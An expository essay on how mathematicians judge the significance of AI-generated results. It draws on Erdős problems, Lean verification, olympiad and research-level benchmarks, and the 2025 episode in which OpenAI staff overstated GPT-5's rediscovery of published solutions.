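# Judging the significance of AI-generated mathematical results

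## How mathematicians decide that a result matters

An AI-generated mathematical result is a proof, counterexample or construction that an AI system found, alone or under human direction. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, traces how quickly these results have advanced. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometric conjecture of Paul Erdős, and in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Mathematicians have long checked whether proofs are correct, now partly with computers, but they have never had an agreed procedure for deciding whether a result matters, even when people wrote all the proofs.

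Judging a result is hard partly because its correctness, novelty, difficulty and significance are easy to confuse. A result is correct if the proof establishes what its author claims to prove. It is novel if neither the result nor an easy route to it was already in the literature. Its difficulty is the effort a skilled mathematician would need to find a proof. Its significance is how much it matters to a field, through what it explains, connects or makes possible.

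A short theorem of Erdős shows that a result can matter a great deal without being hard to prove. It concerns N points, with every pair joined by a red or blue line. If N is large enough, some k of the points must have all their connecting lines in one colour, and R(k) is the smallest such N. Erdős proved that R(k) is at least 2^(k/2) by colouring each line with a coin toss. The k(k−1)/2 lines within a set of k points then all match with probability 2 × 2^(−k(k−1)/2). Multiplying by the number of ways to choose k points from N gives the expected number of single-coloured sets. For N = 2^(k/2) and k of at least three, that number is below one, so at least one colouring must have no such set.

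A student can follow the proof in a few minutes. The result is famous because combinatorialists learned from it to pick an example at random when they could not construct one, and a whole class of problems then became almost trivial. As Timothy Gowers (2000) points out in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, its fame does not come from its difficulty, the age of the question, or a large number of applications.

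### The signs that stood in for significance

Nobody could have measured that influence on the day Erdős published. Evidence of significance comes late, so mathematicians have relied on signs they can see earlier.

The most familiar sign that a result matters is how long the problem had stayed open, and it is most useful when combined with who had tried to solve it. If able people have spent years on a question, they evidently thought it worth the time, and the standard techniques have presumably failed, so whoever solves it has probably found something the field lacked. Gowers reasoned this way about the upper bound for the Ramsey number R(k) when the question was still open and he had spent many months on it. The known argument shows that R(k) is at most 4^k by throwing away most of the points and looking at small neighbourhoods of a few. A better bound seemed to need an argument about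 the whole network, and graph theorists had no example of one to follow. He therefore thought a solution was "almost bound to introduce a major new technique". The problem's age alone would not have justified his confidence, which rested on his own and other people's failed attempts.

Mathematicians choosing which problems to spend months on used the name of the person who posed a problem as a filter. UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, a website on his questions in that field, paraphrases Erdős's view that a well-chosen problem isolates an essential difficulty and serves as a benchmark for progress. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he offered a token $10 or $25 for many problems and sums into the thousands for those he considered important or difficult. But he posed thousands of questions, so his name on one of them is a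 much weaker sign that it matters than a large prize.

Publication in a leading journal was a sign that a result mattered because editors had to ration it. In *What is good mathematics?*, Terence Tao (2007) counts pages in top journals among the subject's scarce resources, along with money, time, attention and talent. Referees spent days or weeks on a paper, so acceptance meant that someone competent had found it worth the effort. This holds only as long as volunteers can keep up with submissions.

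New methods, links between fields and later use are more direct signs of significance. Szemerédi's theorem says that any set of whole numbers with positive density contains arithmetic progressions (evenly spaced runs such as 5, 11, 17, 23) of every length. To prove it, Endre Szemerédi devised a way of approximating very large networks by simpler models, and this "regularity lemma" is now used in areas from graph theory to computer science. Hillel Furstenberg then reproved the theorem by translating it into ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. This led to further theorems, some of which had no elementary proof when Tao wrote. Connecting two fields used to require a person who had learned both and could explain each to specialists in the other. Later use was the most reliable sign, since people seldom learn a tool that doesn't help them, but it could take decades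 to appear.

These signs tended to occur together because a proof took a person months or years. A solver usually had to understand the area and often built tools on the way, so progress on one goal of mathematics tended to bring progress on the others, as Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Proofs that take little effort weaken some of these signs more than others. A history of failed human attempts is still informative whoever finally succeeds, but it is less safe to assume that the solver understood the solution.

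### Understanding, quality and problem-solving

Mathematicians also disagree about what these signs indicate. William Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, argued that mathematicians succeed when they enable people to think more clearly and effectively about mathematics. He rejected the picture of the subject as a production line for definitions, theorems and proofs. He wrote that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise that they wanted understanding rather than the list. He interpreted the dispute over the four-colour theorem in the same way. Many mathematicians were unhappy when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colours suffice for any map. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they still wanted a proof a person could understand.

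Thurston's main evidence was his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field and warning students away, saying he was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of approachable questions remained, and blamed the departures on papers that outsiders could not learn from and a system of credit that left newcomers little to gain. He took the opposite approach when he turned to three-dimensional spaces, and that field thrived. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, explained his ways of thinking, and was slow to publish theorems he could already prove.

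Thurston's comparison is suggestive, but it rests on his own memories of two fields, and he was not a neutral witness. He was defending his work on three-dimensional spaces, which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited as an example of speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) describes this context as often forgotten. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn granted that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate. They complained, however, that he had steered the discussion away from honest labelling of what authors have and have not proved, and from the goal of a proof in the written record. Without a proof, a community can come to share an understanding of a vivid idea that is false.

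Tao lists twenty-one kinds of good mathematics, including the solution of a major problem, a new technique, a unifying theory, clear exposition, good taste in questions, rigour, beauty and depth, and he leaves the list open. He sees no obvious way to rank them on one scale, and he warns that a field can suffer if its members pursue one or two at the expense of the rest. For example, he imagines a field whose members use ad hoc methods to solve problems that share no theme or purpose.

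Tao thinks the best mathematics should belong to a larger story, and he uses Szemerédi's theorem as his case study. Mathematicians eventually proved it in four different ways, using direct combinatorics, ergodic theory, Fourier analysis and hypergraphs. None of these methods was enough to prove that the primes contain long arithmetic progressions, because the primes are too sparse. Ben Green and Tao proved it by combining ideas from several of the approaches with a construction from a paper that Goldston and Yıldırım had retracted because of an unrelated error and later repaired. So a paper can be valuable to other mathematicians before it is wholly correct. Tao concedes that it is difficult to predict which results will become part of a larger story, so his test is a poor guide when a result has just been announced.

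Gowers gives problem-solving more weight. He asks mathematicians whether the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. He says most would see truth in both statements, but many lean towards one. He was defending combinatorics against the charge that it is a collection of isolated problems. He answers that its important ideas are loose principles such as "choose at random", which seldom appear as formal theorems, and that a result is valuable to later problem-solvers if studying it makes them better at solving problems. By this standard, a theory should be judged by whether it allows people to solve interesting problems. Halmos (1982), in a Czech printing of his essay *The Heart of Mathematics*, likewise remarks that theorems can be trivial and problems can be deep, and that people who see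 problems as the core of mathematics are not necessarily wrong.

Gowers and Thurston disagree less than they seem to. A principle makes someone better at solving problems only after somebody has extracted it from a proof, so a proof that nobody studies contributes little on either account. They differ more over ingenious solutions to self-contained puzzles, which Gowers is more willing to defend. Neither speaks for the whole profession. *As Thurston Says* (Hanna and Larvor, 2020) criticises the habit of drawing general conclusions from quotations of famous mathematicians, and reviews empirical work that found mathematicians' opinions about their own practice to be diverse and unstable.

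### Erdős problems and Bloom's website

Erdős posed many self-contained puzzles in papers and letters until his death in 1996, and some of them are much more than puzzles. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them at erdosproblems.com because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. An "Erdős problem" now usually means an entry on that site.

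An entry on the Erdős Problems site gives the problem's statement, its status, any prize and the partial results. In March 2025, one entry had a $5,000 prize for settling whether a set of positive whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity must contain arithmetic progressions of every length. It also listed the cases and bounds already proved. Bloom chose the most sensible reading where Erdős had been vague. In August 2025 Bloom added a comments section, and a community of professionals and amateurs formed around it.

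The site lists a problem as open if Bloom knows of no published solution, even if few people have tried to solve it. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom hoped modern techniques would solve many of the more obscure problems and leave a core of interesting and difficult ones. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 entries changed from open to solved, some because a reader had found a proof that was years old. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted 1,221 problems in the database on 17 October 2026, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were not.

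### What Lean checks

Willems also counted 318 problems with a solution in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. A small core program, called the kernel, does the checking. Mathlib is Lean's main shared library, and Liu describes it as covering much of the undergraduate curriculum and a substantial amount of graduate mathematics. New proofs can build on it instead of starting from the axioms. In 1994 Thurston considered formal proofs of this kind "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, though he expected useful programs before many years passed.

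A successful check means that correctness no longer depends on the reputation or diligence of whoever wrote the proof, as Tao's 2026 essay puts it. This is a large gain when the writer is an anonymous amateur or a machine. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement. Suppose a mathematician asks whether something holds for all large numbers, and a careless translator writes "all numbers". The kernel will then accept a trivial failure at n = 1 as a disproof. This kind of mismatch, between a formal or literal version of a problem and the question its author meant, is called a misformalization, and people have to catch it by reading. The kernel also does not search the literature for an earlier proof or measure the result's significance.

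### Significance and evidential value

An AI-generated result can also matter for its evidential value, which is what it shows about the system's ability, regardless of what the result is worth to mathematics.

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a young AI enthusiast, posted an AI-generated proof for Erdős Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He and his collaborator Liam Price believed this was the first time an AI system had, on its own, resolved an Erdős problem that people had not. Quanta Magazine notes that the problem was not particularly important, yet "solving it with AI still felt important". A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. This discovery made almost no difference to mathematics, but it greatly weakened the claim about AI, because the model had not been the first to solve the problem and might have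 drawn on the old solution.

How strongly a theorem demonstrates an AI system's ability depends partly on how it was found, which the finished proof does not reveal. A theorem found at the first attempt is stronger evidence than the same theorem found once in a thousand tries. Tao complains that companies and users often leave out the number of attempts, along with the human help, the computing cost and the overlap with earlier literature. Because the division of labour between humans and AI is hard to record, the research organisation Epoch AI changed how it credits solutions in *Open Problems*, its list of unsolved problems. It used to credit AI only with fully autonomous solutions and humans with all the rest. In September 2026 it added a "human + AI" label for solutions that people had actively directed but would probably not have reached without AI.

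Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests AI systems on 68 problems that Bloom selected from his site. To solve one, a system must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. A solution may interest number theorists, and it is also evidence of the system's ability.

In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities of new technology may come to determine what counts as mathematically significant, both in the kinds of problem people pursue and in the forms of proof they value. The choice of problems has already changed for Noga Alon at Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems and has now stopped trying to solve more. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine.

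## What solving competition and test problems shows

Competitions for school pupils were an early measure of AI systems' mathematical ability. Mathematicians have since built tests closer to research, and some have tried to decide how much a problem matters before any system attempts it.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) face six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours. Each written proof earns up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28, a silver-medal result one point below the cutoff for gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry in its own symbolic language. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that experts first translated the problems into these formal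 languages, so people had already done part of the work of interpreting them.

In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems and scored 35 points. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English. Liu reports that former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google DeepMind's result was officially certified.

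*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an official 2026 IMO entry from NVIDIA, built on a model that anyone can download. Three versions of the model produced 384 attempted proofs of each problem. A proof passed the system's internal check only if it was judged complete and correct in all 16 AI reviews. If none passed, the system used the criticisms to rewrite the best attempts, for up to eight rounds. Official IMO graders gave the entry 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Comparisons with student medalists are limited because no student gets to write 384 attempts at each problem.

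The company's internal AI judges had put the total score at about 32, and so did a separate panel of AI models after the contest. Both gave credit for proofs of problems 3 and 6, the two that had taken the most effort, but the official graders thought those proofs nearly worthless. Agreement between AI judges was poor evidence on those two problems, so it matters whether people outside the company marked a score.

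None of these solutions had much significance for mathematics. Whoever sets an olympiad problem already has a proof, so another proof establishes no new theorem. Contestants also know that a short solution exists and that it needs only methods a well-prepared pupil could have learned. They can abandon any approach that grows too long or requires advanced theory. A researcher working on an open conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, let alone whether current methods can settle it.

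The same features made the results strong evidence. Graders know the answers and can mark to a common scheme, and because every problem has a solution, a failure counts against the solver. The syllabus barely changes, so results from different years are roughly comparable. The problems are new each year, so a system cannot simply recall the answers. All six problems count towards the score, which makes it harder to report only the successes, a practice Tao says is common elsewhere.

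This evidence loses value with repetition. A gold medal in 2025 showed that a general-purpose model could write long, correct proofs under contest conditions, which had been in doubt. By 2026 NVIDIA could publish the training data and code for a system that did the same, and another gold medal would change few minds. Contest results were also never strong evidence about research, because much of research is finding out what to prove.

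### First Proof's unpublished lemmas

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to test AI on problems closer to research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions that came up in their own work, most of them lemmas, which are smaller results proved on the way to a larger one. The contributors had proved each one in about five pages and had never posted the answers online. They had also tried roughly 20 questions on commercial AI systems beforehand, partly to check for earlier answers they didn't know about. They then published the ten questions with encrypted answers and gave everyone about a week to solve them.

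The main advantage of these problems over older ones is that their answers are not on the internet. However, the contributors knew that each question had a short solution, and they conceded that many were not important enough to publish on their own. Solving one would show more about research ability than solving an olympiad problem does, but the result would hardly be more significant.

Liu reports that reviewers judged about five of an OpenAI model's ten solutions correct. A majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that drafts, checks and revises proofs in English. These counts come from different reviews, so they don't show that Aletheia was better. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. The organisers had set no grading rules. According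 to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and sometimes could not tell how much of the work people had done.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the second batch themselves and describe it in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). They asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, each contributor recorded what was new in the argument, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. The organisers then tried the candidate problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes each. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. None of these models solved any of the remaining ten problems. The final scores therefore apply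 to lemmas that public models had failed to prove in a quick attempt, and a random sample of lemmas might have been easier.

Four systems took the test in late May and early June. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The others were "harnesses" from academic teams, meaning programs that call public models many times and combine the results. Thirty experts refereed 39 solutions without knowing which system had written which. The possible verdicts were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. An error counted as minor only if the referee was sure a specialist could fix it and the fix wouldn't need checking.

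Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning a verdict of minor revisions or better. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best single system got six or seven basically right. Referees often disagreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which reuses the data to test AI proof-checkers, discarded one system's answers as too full of errors and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. This left 16 of about 30 solutions.

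Computing costs varied widely between systems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost between $8 and $16 per problem, and $117 in all. The harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, which called the same model, cost between $189 and $757 per problem. ProofCouncil, built mainly by researchers at ETH Zürich, cost $951 on a single problem in metric geometry, on which no system made substantial progress. The organisers concluded that harnesses can improve on the models they call, but at a substantial price.

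The verdicts alone are a poor guide to what the systems achieved. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years when he solved it. He wrote in advance that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems passed, all by adapting his published proof to the new setting. ProofCouncil copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him, and the referees thought a journal would probably have rejected the paper immediately for this. It passed because the organisers had ruled that a correct proof could not fail for poor citation.

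Another solution shows that a system can prove something new and still miss the main idea. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov considered a list of weights that add up to one, where each weight is kept independently with probability p. They asked for which p the kept weights total at least p with probability at least p. Their key idea was to connect this question to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an almost 40-year-old problem about how many subsets of a list of numbers have a non-negative sum. A known partial result on that conjecture then settles every p up to 10^(−46). ProofCouncil settled the case where p is one divided by a whole number, found counterexamples for most larger p, and proved a further family of cases that appeared to be new. Its main tool was an instance of the conjecture in a different form. The solution passed with minor revisions, although it did not identify the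 connection to the conjecture, which the contributors considered the most important part of their work.

One system solved a stochastic differential equation problem that its contributors had needed four or five weeks and a mix of specialists to solve. The system took a new approach, different from theirs, that impressed the referees.

The organisers released the solutions to a third batch on 14 October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results for five systems, each with 24 hours and one attempt. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and the other three systems solved four, three and none. The problems were new and the scoring had changed, so the rise from the second batch is only a rough measure of progress.

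### Open problems on a fixed budget

First Proof's contributors always had an answer to compare the AI's solution with. A test of whether AI can solve open problems needs another way to check the solutions.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Open Problems list consists of questions from working mathematicians, limited to those where a program can check a solution. A system might have to produce a graph, polynomial or algorithm with certain properties, which can be very hard to find but quick to test. Epoch AI counted 50 such problems in August 2026. Most open problems don't fit this format because they ask for a proof of a general statement. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the 50 have no solution of the required kind. In July it removed two problems because the checking programs might have failed to recognise a correct answer.

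Lean avoids these difficulties because a system can submit a proof of any statement that Lean can express, or of its negation. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used Lean to test models on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database of number sequences and observations about them that people contribute. With at most $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30%. On a random sample of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%. In the $50 runs, each success cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model.

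Adamczewski cautions that most of these "open" conjectures had probably received little attention. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific contributor, had proposed 37% of them. For 47%, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence listed no references or links. Google DeepMind's researchers had originally picked the conjectures by asking the company's Gemini model for problems that were interesting but not famous, which excluded the questions most likely to matter.

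Bloom himself chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős from 652 open problems on his site, picking the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. At a minimum, a solution, positive or negative, had to interest many people in the field and deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. The list includes the $5,000 question about reciprocals and arithmetic progressions and many problems with no prize, but leaves out some with large prizes. Bloom had previously criticised people for using his whole site as a benchmark, because the problems vary so much in importance, difficulty and the effort people have put into them.

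Each of five models got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. Two of those four, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had settled more than 40% of Adamczewski's sample of 100 with a smaller budget. The success rates differ greatly even though the problems in both sets are equally "open". This doesn't show that AI is worse at important problems as such, because Bloom selected for difficulty as well as interest.

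Because the list of problems is fixed, the two successes can be expressed as a success rate of 3%. At $300 an attempt, that is about $10,000 per solution. Epoch then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and the number of settled conjectures rose to five. By then it had used more than $220,000 of computing. Epoch rightly reports these attempts separately from the score, since a reader who heard only about five solved Erdős problems would get a much more favorable impression. It also left one disproof out of the main score after discovering that its software had undercounted the model's spending.

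### Rating importance in advance

When selecting these problems, Bloom tried to judge their importance before anyone knew who or what would solve them. Afterwards, an enthusiast may exaggerate the importance of an obscure result because an AI system found it, as happened briefly with Problem 333, while a sceptic may decide that a question can't have been very deep because a machine answered it.

The Erdős–Sós conjecture is a good test because GPT-6 Astra's proof is so short that a sceptic might be tempted to dismiss the result. Erdős and Vera Sós proposed in 1962 that any network of n points with more than (k−2)n/2 lines must contain every tree on k points, where a tree is a connected network with no loops. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, and Fan Chung called it "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory" in her collection of Erdős's graph problems.

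Bloom summarizes the proof as a count of pairs in a network with n points and m lines. Each pair consists of an ordering of the points and a position j such that a line joins the first point to the point in position j. There are 2m ways to choose the two joined points and their order, n−1 choices of j, and (n−2)! ways to arrange the rest, which gives 2m(n−1)! pairs. For any tree on k points, an induction shows that the number of pairs is at most (k−2)n! plus the number in which the first j points contain a copy of the tree rooted at the first point. If the network contains no copy of the tree, that second number is zero, so 2m(n−1)! is at most (k−2)n! and m is at most (k−2)n/2. Any network with more lines must therefore contain the tree.

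The problem was probably hard, though someone who saw only this argument might guess otherwise. Bloom's list and Chung's description, which assessed the problem before it was solved, show that specialists had wanted the answer and failed to find it. The proof's short length doesn't count against it, since Erdős's coin-tossing argument was even shorter.

Bloom's list is less independent of the solver than it looks. He compiled it in August 2026, after AI systems had already settled many problems on the site, including the unit-distance conjecture, so the problems those systems could easily solve were gone before he chose. His requirement also refers to a paper by a human, who could usually have explained the ideas behind the proof, whereas an AI system may deliver only the theorem.

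A question's rating is also a poor guide to how much a particular answer achieves. Erdős and Paul Turán studied sets of n whole numbers and counted the primes that divide the sum of at least one pair. They proved that the count grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for any improvement in the rate of growth. GPT-6 Astra proved that the count grows at least as fast as the square root of n. If we ignore constant factors, that raises the bound for a million numbers from about 14 to 1,000. The benchmark would have given the same credit for a proof of growth only slightly faster than log n.

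By contrast, the model's disproof of Problem 1 left much of the question open. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious one. It asks how small the largest member of a set of n positive whole numbers can be if all its subsets have different sums. The first n powers of two meet this condition, with a largest member of 2^(n−1), and Erdős conjectured that no set could improve on this by more than a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for large enough n, the largest member can be less than any chosen fraction of 2^n. The proof doesn't show how large n must be, and the best general lower bound remains of order 2^n divided by the square root of n, so mathematicians still don't know how fast the minimum grows.

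The value of the method is even harder to judge in advance. Bloom expected that solutions to most of his problems would contain important new ideas, but allowed that some might be solved by a small change to a known technique. Experts can tell which has happened only by studying the proof. Bloom found the disproof of Problem 1 more natural after recasting it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. Problem 571 concerns how many lines a network can have before it must contain a given pattern. Bloom considered its proof the hardest of the five and thought it would take time to work out how it relates to the large existing literature.

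First Proof partly solves this problem because its contributors described the central idea of each proof in advance, as well as the question. Referees could then see that a system had borrowed Schwartz's argument or missed Milojević and Sudakov's connection. This way of assessing methods works only for results that somebody has already proved, because an open problem has no earlier proof to compare with the new argument.

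Any such rating also depends on who makes it. Bloom called his choices very personal and subjective, and seven of his problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. Gemini was also asked to pick "mathematically interesting" conjectures for OEIS Open. Those words meant much less there than in Bloom's selection rule, because Bloom knew the history of his problems and was publicly stating his own judgment.

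Finally, a list of problems tests only the ability to answer questions that somebody has already chosen. Epoch's Lean tests give no credit for proving that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, although mathematicians might regard that as the definitive result about the conjecture. Epoch quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them. First Proof's organisers consider the search for good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proof, but in June 2026 they had no concrete proposal for testing it.

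## Erdős problems whose answers were already in print

OpenAI's GPT-5 model found solutions to ten Erdős problems in papers that mathematicians had already published, some of them decades earlier. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced these as the first solutions to the problems. The proofs were sound but not new, so they showed much less about the model's mathematical ability than the announcement implied.

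### The October 2025 claim

In *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Howlett (2026) traces the episode to Mehtaab Sawhney, a Columbia mathematician who was browsing Bloom's site one evening. He thought Problem 339 looked too straightforward to still be open. It concerns any set of whole numbers for which every large enough number is a sum of at most r members. The squares are one example, with r = 4. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the sums of exactly r different members always make up at least some fixed fraction of the whole numbers.

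In the past, Sawhney would have searched Google until he found a reference. This time he gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and it found a published solution on its first try. Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne had shown about twenty years earlier, in *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results*, that the answer is yes.

Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then ran the same search on every problem that the site listed as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Sawhney and Sellke gave the model a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution despite the "open" label, or for significant partial progress if it found none. They automated many of the queries and used GPT-5 to filter the answers.

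The first public account was accurate. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). Sellke then posted about ten more problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described these as "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had "all been open for decades". Changing "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" made the claim false. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* reports that Weil said he had misunderstood Sellke's post.

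Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about, and the "open" label on his site had never meant that no such papers existed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Weil deleted his post.

Bubeck had also promoted the ten solutions. He deleted that post too, saying that people had misunderstood him. Gary Marcus rejected this explanation in *Erdosgate*, and The Decoder objected that Bubeck had used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" although he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. In his defence, Bubeck had said plainly about a week earlier that the solution to Problem 339 was old. He later wrote in a longer post that he had been excited about AI helping people navigate existing knowledge, rather than discovering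 results on its own.

In the final count, which Bubeck and colleagues gave in November, the search had found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten others. Press reports had given the second number as eleven, apparently because Sellke's original list included Problem 1041, where GPT-5 had corrected a misprint in the statement. The search also led to one new result. Sawhney and Sellke settled Problem 848 by combining an idea from GPT-5 with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site.

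The references were generally accurate and easy to check. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented ones, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. The site still listed 685 problems as open at the end of October, so the search had found complete solutions to fewer than 2% of the open entries.

### How a solved problem stays on the open list

Erdős scattered his problems through more than 1,500 papers, and the solutions are just as widely scattered. As a graduate student, Sawhney worked on Problem 490 and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful question. He eventually found that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't identify the problem.

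People discussing Problem 339 on Bloom's site missed the paper that had settled it, even though the paper has Erdős's name in its title. Erdős and Graham had posed the question in a 100-page collection that about 700 later works cite. Anyone searching by keyword would have had to guess the phrase "restricted addition", which doesn't appear in the site's statement of the problem.

A solution can be even harder to find when it uses different vocabulary. Problem 515 concerns entire functions, functions given by a power series that converges everywhere. Erdős asked whether, for every such function f that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|f|^λ is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper answers a more general question about integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its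 average around the circle. If F is λ times the logarithm of |f|, then e^(−F) is 1/|f|^λ. The paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. Sawhney and Sellke also had to confirm that its definition of "subharmonic" allows for points where f is zero and the logarithm is infinite, and GPT-5 pointed them to the relevant passages.

The solution to Problem 1043 was hard to find because it takes up only a few lines. In 1958, Erdős and his coauthors considered the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient one has absolute value at most one. They asked whether this region always has a shadow of length at most 2 in some direction. Christian Pommerenke published a counterexample in 1961, with every shadow longer than 2.386, but he put it in a side comment between two theorems. The review of his paper in MathSciNet, a standard database of mathematical literature, does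 not mention it. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

According to the website entry *Problem #333*, a theorem in Erdős's 1977 paper with Newman already implied the answer to the problem Barreto and Price tried at Christmas, but Erdős and Graham seem to have overlooked this.

### A remark from 1981 and a contest problem from 2012

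Problem 1089 concerns g_d(n), the smallest number of points in d-dimensional space that guarantees at least n different distances between them. The entry *Problem #1089* attributes the question to Kelly. Erdős thought it easy to see that g_d(n) grows at least as fast as d^(n−1). The harder question was whether g_d(n) divided by d^(n−1) approaches a limit as d increases.

The case n = 3 illustrates what an answer involves. There are d(d+1)/2 points with d+1 coordinates of which two are one and the rest are zero. Each point's coordinates add up to two, so the points lie in a flat d-dimensional space, and any two of them are either √2 or 2 apart. This many points therefore can't guarantee a third distance. By the late 1970s mathematicians had proved that (d+1)(d+4)/2 + 1 points always do. Both numbers, divided by d², approach 1/2 as d grows, so the limit exists and equals 1/2.

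For larger n, the same construction with n−1 ones gives a lower bound, but a solution also needs an upper bound close enough to match it. Howlett reports that Google's Gemini, which Google DeepMind was running on the site's open problems, found the solution in an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper. Whoever wrote the remark did not realise that it solved the problem. This is plausible, because a geometer can ask how large a set with only a few distances can be without ever seeing the question in Erdős's form. The connection was missing from the site's sources for more than forty years.

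With Problem 397, an AI system produced a proof before people noticed the earlier solution. Write B(m) for the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. The problem asks whether only finitely many products of these numbers are equal when all the values of m involved are different. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397* records that Somani, using ChatGPT, found infinitely many. For every whole number a of at least 2, and c = 8a² + 8a + 1,

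B(a) × B(2a+2) × B(c) = B(a+1) × B(2a) × B(c+1).

School algebra is enough to check this. The ratio B(m+1)/B(m) is 4 − 2/(m+1). Applying this to the terms involving a reduces the identity to B(c+1)/B(c) = 4 − 1/(2a+1)². This holds exactly when c+1 = 2(2a+1)², which gives the value of c above. For example, when a = 2, B(2) × B(6) × B(49) = B(3) × B(4) × B(50).

Somebody had already asked the question on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematics, and Elkies had replied with a different construction. Bloom believes that Elkies's construction also gives infinitely many solutions, but this is not yet clear. Liu notes that the supposedly open question had appeared even earlier, as Problem 3 on the first day of the 2012 test that China used to select school pupils for its International Mathematical Olympiad team.

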